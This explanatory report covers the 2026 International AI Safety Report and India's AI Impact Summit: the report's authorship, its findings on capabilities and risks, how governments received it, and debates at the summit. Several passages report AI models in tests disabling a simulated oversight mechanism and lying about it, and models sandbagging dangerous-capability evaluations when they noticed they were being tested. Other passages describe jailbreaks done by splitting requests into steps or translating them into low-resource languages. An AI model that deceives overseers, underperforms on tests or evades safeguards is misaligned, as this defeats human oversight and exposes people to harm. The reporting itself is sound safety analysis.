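# The 2026 International AI Safety Report and the New Delhi AI Impact Summit

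## What are the report and the summit, and how are they connected?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring survey of the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how to reduce it. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026. On 16 February the Indian government opened the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI that Britain started in 2023.

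Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, signed one of the report's three forewords, and his ministry then hosted the summit. The report covers the dangers of the most advanced AI, while most of the summit's themes concerned access to AI and its use for growth and public services. Vaishnaw was involved in both largely because of their shared history, which began at Bletchley Park.

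### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit focused on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the subject, according to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The governments present also agreed to support an independent international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. In the chair's statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the British government announced that it had commissioned Bengio to produce the report.

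The report grew out of the summits, and its publication has followed their schedule. An interim version appeared in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. The full first edition came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page.

Meanwhile, the summits' focus shifted away from safety. At Seoul, governments put innovation and inclusivity next to safety and called for cooperation on all three, in a declaration that the Prime Minister of Canada published. At Paris, in February 2025, the event became the AI Action Summit, and 61 countries joined a declaration on inclusive AI. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* notes that India co-chaired that meeting, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India would host the next one. Brookings' *Takeaways from the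 India AI Impact Summit*, written by participants, describes New Delhi as a turn from AI safety as the organising frame towards adoption and development, though that turn had begun at Seoul.

### Who writes the report

Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A team of more than 30 drafted it under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior advisers, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

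Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, each nominated a member. Panel members gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for handling disagreements in the first edition. The chair and the secretariat look for consensus among panel members. If they cannot find it, the chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The chair also makes the final decision on scope, the choice of writers and wording.

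Governments therefore can't remove anything from the report, and none has formally endorsed its contents. India's seat on the panel is evidence that it wanted to take part, but only weak evidence that its government agrees with the findings. Seats can also lapse. The UK government's July 2025 list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* includes an official from the US Department of Commerce, but the published report has no American nominee.

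The report's administration is less international than its authorship. The secretariat consists of nine people at the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The British state owns the copyright. Britain took on the secretariat until countries could agree on a permanent home, and still ran it when the second edition appeared, more than two years after the Bletchley Park summit. This doesn't show that British officials steered the text, and the rules give them little formal room to do so. But a sceptical government elsewhere could reasonably see the report as a British and Canadian project with an international advisory board.

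The report makes no policy recommendations. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) covers a session in New Delhi on 20 February where Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and a former White House science official, defended this approach. She argued that the report should give everyone a shared base of evidence and leave the choices to others. Bengio, who was less content with this, suggested at the same session that scientists could add policy options and set out the likely consequences of each without picking one. Governments can easily welcome the report because they can accept everything in it without acting on it, which also makes its influence hard to trace.

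### What the report covers, and what it dropped

The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or coding. It does not cover narrower systems, such as a program that only reads X-rays. Bengio and colleagues consider only "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. Some of these harms, such as fraud with AI-generated content, are already well documented, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

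The 2026 International AI Safety Report aims to help policymakers with what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but good evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for firm data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report therefore tries to set out what researchers already know and where the gaps are.

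The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2026 edition leaves out. Bengio gives two reasons for the change in his foreword. Uncertainty about frontier risks is especially high, so careful analysis is most valuable there, and a narrower report complements other efforts, above all the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN chose the panel's 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Bengio adds that the change followed extensive consultation. The narrower focus also has a precedent in Bletchley Park, where the signatories singled out frontier risks while recognising broader concerns such as fairness and privacy.

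Leaving environmental impact and bias to others is a sensible division of labour, but it reduced the report's overlap with the New Delhi summit. Those were two of the topics where a report on AI risk would have been most directly relevant to the summit's programme. Some overlap remained, chiefly in the sections on labour markets and on risks to human autonomy.

### How India designed the summit, and when

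The word "Impact" in the summit's name expressed its purpose. MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025), posted on the Indian government's citizen-participation website, described the meeting as a shift "from action to measurable impact", alluding to the Action Summit in Paris. Indian officials wanted AI to serve inclusive growth, social development and a healthier planet, and they wanted developing countries to help shape it.

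The summit had three guiding principles, which India called sutras: People, Planet and Progress. Under these were seven themes, or chakras, each with its own international working group. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from India's official press office, the Press Information Bureau, sets out their aims.

| Chakra | Aim |
|---|---|
| Human Capital | Training people for work with AI and easing the move between jobs |
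| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that serves and represents diverse communities |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | Faster research and wider scientific collaboration |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources and supports climate resilience |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Fairer access to the basic resources for building AI |
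| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Higher productivity and inclusive development |

Only one of the seven rows covers safety. The press office's examples in that row are projects on bias and transparency, a scheme to bring AI to informal workers, and the new IndiaAI Safety Institute. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, which each have their own section in the report.

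Indian officials were open about why they chose this emphasis. In a September 2025 speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in Vaishnaw's ministry, called AI "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) to become rich before their populations age. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras who chaired the Safe and Trusted AI group, gave a second reason after the event in a Carnegie India interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). Responding to the complaint that India had sidelined safety, he said existential risk is a fine topic for countries that do not depend on AI for basic services, but he thought it the wrong place to begin where AI could improve health care and schooling for very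 large numbers of people.

India had settled the summit's name, three sutras and seven chakras before the 2026 report was published. The name was in official use by 28 May 2025, when the government opened MyGov's *Logo Design Contest for the AI Impact Summit* (2025); the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Logo Unites Ethics, Heritage, and Modern AI Vision* (2025) confirms the date. The consultation on themes ran from 6 to 30 June. On 18 September, four and a half months before the report came out, the ministry unveiled the logo and the main initiatives, and *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives*, a notice from NeGD, the ministry's e-governance division, lists all the sutras and chakras.

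The working groups were also well under way by then. The Safe and Trusted AI group met behind closed doors in Chennai in December 2025, during a two-day conference at Ravindran's institute. According to IIT Madras (2025), the conference covered governance guidelines and a shared store of safety resources, and an official of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, said there that the group's discussions would feed into the leaders' declaration. Other groups met in Lucknow on 12 January (IndiaAI, *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group*) and in Hyderabad on 16 January (Digital India, *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Hyderabad*).

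The published 2026 report therefore cannot have shaped the summit's name, principles or themes. It could at most have affected what people said in the sessions and how they worded the final texts. However, the first edition had been available since January 2025, before any of these dates, so Indian planners could have drawn on the series. Some people were also involved in both the report and the summit. Ravindran was India's nominee to the report's Expert Advisory Panel. The panel's members reviewed a draft before publication and, under their terms of reference, were to promote the findings at home. Stuart Russell, one of the report's senior advisers, attended the September unveiling. If the report's ideas reached the summit early, it was probably through people like them.

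### The two ministers' forewords

The report has forewords by Bengio, Vaishnaw and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety. The two ministers' forewords do not follow the split that their countries' reputations might suggest, with the British minister warning about danger and the Indian minister talking about growth.

Narayan's foreword begins with how AI is transforming economies and public services, and it doesn't use the word "risk". He argues that a shared understanding of what AI can do will build trust and encourage adoption, and so bring prosperity. He mentions the AI Security Institute and looks forward to the New Delhi summit, where he says the report "will be showcased".

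Vaishnaw titles his "Enabling equitable access to AI for all", but he is the more specific of the two about safety. He highlights model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. He calls the world's risk management frameworks immature and says that the gaps in evidence need attention "alongside innovation". He also says the report reviews the concentration of power. That topic has no section of its own in the table of contents, though the other two wider impacts he names, on labour markets and human autonomy, do.

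For India and the Global South, Vaishnaw writes, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and "institutional readiness". He adds that responsible openness of models, fair access to data and compute (the processing power that AI runs on), and international cooperation are also essential. He does not explain the connection, but his reasoning is presumably that a country without chips, data or trained regulators can't test the systems it imports or enforce rules on them, so its safety depends partly on access. Forewords are not binding, and ministries write them to be agreeable. Still, this passage is the closest the report comes to the summit's own agenda, and Vaishnaw was the minister about to host the summit.

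## What did the report find about frontier AI risks?

Bengio and colleagues based the 2026 report on evidence published before December 2025, so some of their findings on capabilities are already out of date, and some of their reassurance about risks rested on those findings. The evidence is also much stronger for some risks than for others. For example, fraud with cloned voices is well documented, while the case for worrying about loss of control still comes mostly from laboratory tests and theory.

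### Capabilities and the evaluation gap

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems under competition-like conditions. Bengio and colleagues credit "reasoning" systems, which use extra computing power to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The result is solid, but most of the evidence for these methods comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The report also said most experts agreed that AI could not do mathematics that needs new insight. AI had solved several famous open problems by late 2026, so this is no longer true.

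The report's main figure on coding comes from Kwa and colleagues, who gave AI agents (systems that act on a computer with little supervision) 170 software and research tasks and measured each task's length by how long a human professional takes to do it. In 2025 the best agents could complete tasks of about half an hour with 80% reliability, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They could complete tasks of a little over two hours with 50% reliability, and succeeded less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks. The length of task that agents could complete had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, they would be able to complete tasks lasting several days by 2030.

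Bengio and colleagues treat this trend with some caution. The tasks left out much of what makes real work hard, such as incomplete information, and many employers could not accept a one-in-five failure rate. Even so, progress has been faster than the trend. In late 2026, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AI performance in 2025 was also uneven, which the report calls "jagged". A pop-up advertisement could keep an agent from completing its task, and models that answered graduate-level science questions miscounted the objects in a picture.

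This unevenness contributes to what the report calls the evaluation gap, the failure of tests done before release to predict how useful or risky a system is in real use. The gap also arises because test questions leak into training data, multiple-choice formats reward shortcuts, and nobody can anticipate every use. In one experiment, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI on complex tasks while believing that it had sped them up. Pre-release tests can miss dangers as well as overstate usefulness. The gap is among the better-supported findings in the report because studies in quite different settings point to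 it, but they don't show how large it is for any particular model.

For the years to 2030, the report uses four scenarios that the OECD developed.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but need close human support | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for structured work on a computer | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
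| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks | Fifty years of steady growth in chip power |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and give no probabilities. That is honest, but it means governments have to plan for almost anything. A year later, the first two look less likely. In a forecasting study cited in the report, experts estimated a 50% chance that models would score 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics questions. Models had passed 75% by autumn 2026.

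### Misuse: fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons

The report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Among the misuses, fake content has the clearest record of harm. Criminals have cloned the voices of executives and relatives to trick people into sending money, and in one study listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The total harm is unknown because victims are often too embarrassed to report the crime and most of the data come from collections of individual incidents.

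The report misdescribes its most striking result on cyberattacks. Its summary says an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and its cyberattack section adds that this put the agent in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. The same section later attributes the 77% to the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. That contest did not have over 400 mostly human teams. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe 42 entrants and seven finalists, each of which built a fully automated system.

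In the August 2025 final, these systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, searching open-source software for flaws. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, such as one that crashed the program, and more points for a working repair. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, basing them on old ones, so that models could not simply reproduce the answers from their training data.

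DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77% as the combined result of the finalists, not one agent's score. Together they found 54 of 70 planted flaws. DARPA elsewhere puts the share at 86%, probably because it counts only the flaws eligible for points. Zhang and colleagues list 63 of those, and 54 out of 63 is 86%. The ranking against 400 teams presumably belongs to a different contest.

The correction weakens the claim about a single agent, but the broader finding still holds. The finalists also found 18 previously unknown flaws, according to DARPA. They then searched widely used software for more and had found 83 by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. These teams were working for defenders, but an attacker could use the same skill.

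The evidence on actual attacks comes largely from AI and security companies. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Such reports are good evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI, but much weaker evidence that AI has made attacks more common, since better detection would also increase the number of reported attacks. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, which they attributed to agents losing track during long operations. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so this limit is less reassuring in late 2026 than when the report came out.

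Biological weapons best illustrate the evidence dilemma. There is good evidence that models have relevant knowledge. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But someone trying to make a weapon also needs equipment, controlled materials and practical skill, and a written test can't show how much a model's advice makes up for not having them.

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps with a task is an "uplift study", in which one group attempts the task with AI and another has only the internet. Weapons treaties and security laws prevent researchers from testing the real task, so they use harmless substitutes such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. A later study from Anthropic found that AI without safeguards helped substantially on substitute tasks.

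In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released new models with extra safeguards, such as stronger filters on requests and answers, after tests gave worrying but inconclusive results. Anthropic's tests had not clearly shown that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant danger threshold, but the company put the model under a stricter safety standard because it could not rule out that further tests would show this.

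This seems a reasonable response to the dilemma. Waiting for proof would have meant waiting for an attack or for a study that the law barely allows. Acting early may have blocked some legitimate research, but a company can loosen a filter later if the danger turns out to be small. Governments can't change a law as easily, so the example doesn't settle what they should do. The precautions also left gaps. A survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Newer models have long since replaced o3, and the question of knowledge now matters less than how far the practical barriers still hold.

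### Malfunctions: reliability and loss of control

Plenty of direct evidence shows that AI systems are unreliable, including invented legal precedents, faulty code and bad medical advice. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Bengio and colleagues found that such failures had generally become less common, but that no combination of methods made AI dependable enough for the most critical uses. Agents pose greater risks because they act before a person can check their output, and when several work together, one agent's mistake can spread to the others.

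Another risk is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, this would require systems that have the necessary capabilities, tend to use them against human intentions, and are deployed where they can do serious damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

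Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities. They could not work alone for long enough, and they failed at parts of copying themselves to new computers, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. The systems did show early signs of some of the other abilities. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. These tests show what a model can do under strong prompting, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

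More troublingly, the report found that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use. In its written reasoning during safety tests, o3 sometimes raised the possibility that it was being tested. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, which weakens the report's reassurance. That reassurance still has some support, because agents also failed at long tasks in ordinary commercial use, where developers had good reason to want them to succeed. But those failures were in 2025, and agents can now work alone for much longer, so the conclusion needs fresh evidence before anyone applies it to the models of late 2026.

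### Systemic risks: jobs and human autonomy

The report defines systemic risks as those that come from the wide use of AI across society. It cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are "exposed", meaning that AI could do or assist with some of their tasks. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among young workers in the most exposed occupations, while it held steady or grew for older workers in the same occupations.

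Bengio and colleagues rightly treat this as early evidence. Most studies measure exposure to AI because they have no data on who uses it, and a fall in junior hiring can have other causes. The evidence on young workers was still mixed in late 2026. On the long-run effects, economists disagree mainly about whether AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

The report defines human autonomy as people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. Evidence on risks to autonomy is the most limited of all. In one clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they began working with it. A survey of 666 people linked heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, but it relied on self-ratings and could not show which came first. Studies have found mixed results on whether AI companions, the chatbots people use for friendship or romance,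 make users more or less lonely.

These early results are worth taking seriously mainly because so many people use chatbots. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, so that would be roughly a million people.

### Safeguards and company frameworks

Since no single safeguard is reliable, developers combine several, an approach known as defence-in-depth. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter both requests and answers, and monitor for suspicious accounts. If a dangerous request gets past one safeguard, another may stop it.

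Strong evidence shows that each layer of safeguards can fail. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and users can sometimes get a forbidden answer by splitting their request into harmless-looking steps. Attacks had become harder by late 2025, but they still succeeded fairly often when an attacker had ten attempts. The report has much less evidence on how well combined safeguards work in everyday use. Layering safeguards also does little to reduce systemic risks such as job losses, which can arise even when every system works as intended.

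Twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, usually by tying safeguards to thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm needs additional safeguards. If a model could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, OpenAI says it will halt development until its safeguards meet a higher standard. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own, and few cover harms such as discrimination.

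The report's table of frameworks lists nine American companies, along with Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. It includes no Indian or Chinese developers, although 17 Chinese companies have made separate safety pledges.

The best evidence that frameworks change behaviour is the biological case, where companies applied stricter safeguards under their own rules. There is little other evidence and no standard outside audit. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. The European Union and California have started to turn parts of this practice into law, but it was too early to judge the results when the report appeared.

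### Languages, access and open-weight models

Several of the findings matter particularly for developing countries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, while more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI. The country figures come largely from Windows computers, and Microsoft adjusted them for differences in computer ownership and for use on phones. They are probably least reliable where most people go online by phone. More than a billion people worldwide were using AI by late 2026, but that total doesn't show whether the gap between countries has narrowed.

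AI also works less well in languages that are scarce in its training data. A test across 83 languages found much weaker results for those with few digital resources or non-Latin scripts. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Safeguards are also weaker in such languages, and researchers have got past a model's refusals by translating a harmful request into a language such as Swahili. This gives some support to the link Vaishnaw's foreword drew between safety and inclusion, since a model that is safe in English may be less safe for people who use another language.

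The economic findings are more speculative. One study estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Cheaper automation could also give rich countries less reason to buy services from abroad, which would threaten a path to development that has worked well for India.

Open-weight models can help poorer countries narrow some of these gaps. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it to a neglected language and run it on local machines without sending private data abroad. In 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and in late 2026 they were still some months behind.

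The same openness makes misuse harder to prevent. Users can strip out the safeguards and run the model where no developer can monitor it, and nobody can recall the copies. Dangerous abilities that companies restrict in closed models could therefore become available without restrictions within about a year. Developers can reduce this risk by removing dangerous material from the training data, which one study found ten times as effective against tampering as defences added later.

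One way to judge a release is by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues point out that this is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each adds only a little. Developers who build on an open-weight model also inherit its flaws, and the model's maker cannot ensure they install later fixes. This is a particular problem for countries where few people can test the models they use.

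## How was the report received?

All the governments that took part in the first edition supported the second, except the United States. When the 2026 report came out, Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but had declined to sign the final version. Britain, China and the European Union all kept their names on it.

### What the American refusal meant

The report is not a treaty, so it is misleading to say that governments "sign" it. The official press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describes the report as "backed by" its Expert Advisory Panel. A government backs the report by nominating an expert and letting its name appear in the list of contributors. The panel endorses no policy. The report also includes a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of its chair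 or of the governments that supported it.

The US government's refusal removed only one country from the report. The other 29 countries on the UK government's July 2025 list of panel members all appear in the published version. American experts and companies still took part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers, and many of the writers work at American universities.

The reason for the refusal is unknown. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the American nominee, did not respond to a request for comment. The department may have objected to something in the text, or the government may have been retreating from international agreements, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The second explanation fits the timing, but the United States still endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration later in February.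 According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, it also took part at working level in the meeting where the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, presented its first annual report.

Bengio responded mildly to the American decision, saying "the greater the consensus around the world, the better." The report didn't depend on American support, but most of the leading developers it discusses are American, and the government with the most direct power over them did not back it.

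Other governments showed their approval in small ways. Britain and India supplied forewords. Australia's industry department presents the report on its website and credits the country's panel member, Liming Zhu, and the Australian organisations that reviewed the draft. This publicity is favourable but doesn't commit anyone to act on the findings.

### Bengio's reading

Bengio used the launch to argue that the debate about AI risk had moved from theory to evidence. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published that day by the AI news site Transformer, he said several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He pointed to early signs that frontier models deceive, cheat and notice their situation.

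He is right that the evidence had grown, though for these behaviours it still came mostly from laboratory tests. Bengio had a stronger example from cybersecurity, where hackers allegedly sponsored by China's government used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in real attacks in late 2025. He told Transformer that models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. Because risk management was falling behind, he said, it was up to policymakers to act next.

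Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, did not expect treaties from New Delhi, but thought that summits help countries coordinate informally. Speaking as a researcher rather than as chair, he was more hopeful about the longer run. He expected growing evidence of danger to push countries towards an agreement out of self-interest, as happened with nuclear weapons.

Bengio also thought the media and the public gave too little attention to power, including the risk that companies could use AI to protect monopolies and that politicians could use it against their opponents. His own report is open to a similar complaint, because it has no separate section on the concentration of power.

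Another weakness, which the report's writers had already identified, is that it dates quickly. When they published an interim update in October 2025, they argued in an opinion piece for Transformer that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. That argument has held up well, since many of the 2026 edition's findings on capabilities were out of date before the year ended.

### Press and expert reactions

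Early coverage was respectful and mostly repeated the findings. The German technology site heise online led its article, *AI Safety Report 2026*, with the point that safety practices are not keeping up with capabilities. The article presented AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities as a particular worry, but gave no sign that anyone had checked the report's muddled account of the competition behind its main figure. It also said the report calls for stronger infrastructure and better tools to detect AI-generated content, though Bengio and colleagues discuss such measures without recommending them.

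A week after the launch, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, held a seminar on the report. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) covered it for China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Lead writer Stephen Clare said much more empirical evidence was available than in 2023, when governments first asked for the report. Stephen Casper, another writer, said developers had "a pretty rich toolkit" for making closed models safe. For open models, he thought the main bottlenecks were in risk management and governance, not only in unsolved technical problems.

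Xu's article presents international coordination as the central theme. It gives China's share of the world's notable AI models in 2024 (24.2%) and describes China's own safety framework, but does not mention that the US government had just declined to back the report. Readers in Beijing and Berlin could therefore have formed favourable but rather different impressions of the report.

The experts in these stories were mostly people who had worked on the report, so the coverage is weak evidence of independent approval. The report did receive some outside praise. BISI, a British think tank, called it the most comprehensive international scientific assessment of general-purpose AI risks so far. The report found that safeguards were falling behind capabilities, and BISI expected this finding to put pressure on companies' voluntary frameworks and on international coordination throughout 2026.

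### Ravindran's disagreement

In the June 2026 interview with Carnegie India, the host asked Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report's advisory panel, to name one paper or report on AI safety that everybody should read. He chose the International AI Safety Report, "particularly the previous version", and said he disagreed with many things in the current version.

The host, Nidhi Singh, then interrupted Ravindran, and he never gave his reasons. The wording may also be inaccurate, because the transcript is AI-generated and Carnegie India warns that it may contain errors. Earlier in the interview, he named people's emotional dependence on AI as a risk that gets too little attention. He did not connect this to his disagreement with the report, which does discuss AI companions.

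Ravindran gave no reasons for the remark, but it shows that sitting on the panel implies little about whether someone agrees with the report. He was speaking as an academic, not for the Indian government, and Vaishnaw's foreword was positive. Ravindran also recommended the series when he could have named anything in the field, so he was not hostile to the whole project.

### How visible was the report in New Delhi?

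In the foreword, the British minister had promised that the summit would showcase the report, but some people in New Delhi thought it sidelined the report instead. *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, a newsletter from the Indian news and fact-checking site BOOM, praises the report as one of the most substantive governance documents in circulation and complains that Bengio "never made it to the main stage". According to the newsletter, VIP motorcades held him up in traffic for 45 minutes, and he ended up speaking by video from the Canadian embassy.

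The story about Bengio and the traffic is partly garbled. According to Nolan's Fortune article, *Inside India’s AI Impact Summit* (2026), Bengio was on his way to the embassy's event about the report when road closures stopped him. He addressed the audience by a blurry video link and changed his route so he would not miss a dinner with Prime Minister Modi. Nolan does not suggest that the traffic kept him off the main stage.

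Bengio also gave a keynote on 18 February at a research symposium, which the Government of India's *India to Champion Edge AI Solutions with Real-World Impact* describes as part of the summit. Kankar (2026) reported in *India AI Impact Summit Hosts Research Symposium* that Vaishnaw's ministry led the symposium and held it at Bharat Mandapam, the summit's main venue. BOOM's complaint is wrong if it means that the organisers gave Bengio no prominent place, though it may be fair if "main stage" means the sessions for national leaders.

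DQ India's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* summarises Bengio's keynote, in which he warned about deceptive behaviour, cyber misuse and systems that act to preserve themselves, and said that capabilities were outpacing tests and safeguards. These warnings cover much of the same material as the report. He then went beyond the report and called for developers to stop building goal-driven systems that imitate people and to build models grounded in scientific reasoning instead. That is his personal research position, and listeners may not have noticed that it was not part of the report.

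Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, told the same audience nearly the opposite. He argued that current systems, including large language models, are far from human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world, lack persistent memory and plan poorly over long periods. According to DQ India, he also said their safety controls were not robust enough.

LeCun's argument counts against predictions that human-level AI is close. It is a much weaker objection to the report, because a system that is far from human-level overall can still help someone attack a computer network. Agents have also become much better at long tasks since he spoke, which weakens his point about planning.

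### The session of 20 February

The summit's programme included an hour-long session on the report on 20 February. Bengio opened it and sat on the panel with Alondra Nelson; Adam Beaumont, who directs the UK AI Security Institute; and Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information. The panel was friendly, since Nelson and the moderator, Lee Tiedrich, were both senior advisers to the report, and Beaumont's institute provides much of its secretariat. Teo was the only speaker without a direct role in the report.

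Bengio said the biggest change since 2025 was in agents, which may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," he said, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. He also worried about what happens when agents interact with one another, though he called the evidence early. He wanted people to stop waiting for a single moment when AI reaches human level. Because abilities are uneven, a model could already be dangerous in one area and weak in others, so evaluators need to test each ability separately.

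Beaumont was watching cybersecurity most closely. He said models had improved quickly even in the previous few weeks, although his institute had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks. He wanted many more independent evaluators and said they could use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. Nelson feared that everyone would devise their own tests and that the results would not be comparable. She suggested that researchers agree on a few standard methods and that governments fund early work on risks, as the Human Genome Project did with about 3% of its research budget.

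Teo gave the best argument of the session for why a country that does not build frontier AI should care about the report. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, she said, but it could not run a thriving air hub without caring about how manufacturers build aircraft, who maintains them and how air traffic is managed. A country that wants to adopt AI widely has the same interest in the safety of models from abroad. This makes safety a condition of adoption, which is much closer to India's purpose for the summit than a warning about extinction. The comparison is limited because aviation has agreed standards and established ways to check them, and AI has few of either.

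She was less comfortable with starting from the most extreme risks. According to the Digital Watch transcript, she would begin with "near and present dangers" in South-East Asia, because ministers might lose interest if the discussion felt too theoretical. Almost every policymaker she met was upset about harmful AI-generated images, and Singapore had passed a law requiring online services to remove such images once notified. She also prioritized cybersecurity. The report covers both subjects, so her disagreement was mostly about which risks to raise first. Ravindran similarly argued that existential risk was the wrong opening for a summit in the Global South.

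Teo also asked who should do the checking. People who buy a sofa from IKEA rely on the company having tested it, she said, and users of AI cannot set safety conditions themselves. She thought governments should make some requirements mandatory, while insurance schemes might give developers an incentive to meet others. But badly targeted rules could slow innovation and give citizens a false promise of protection.

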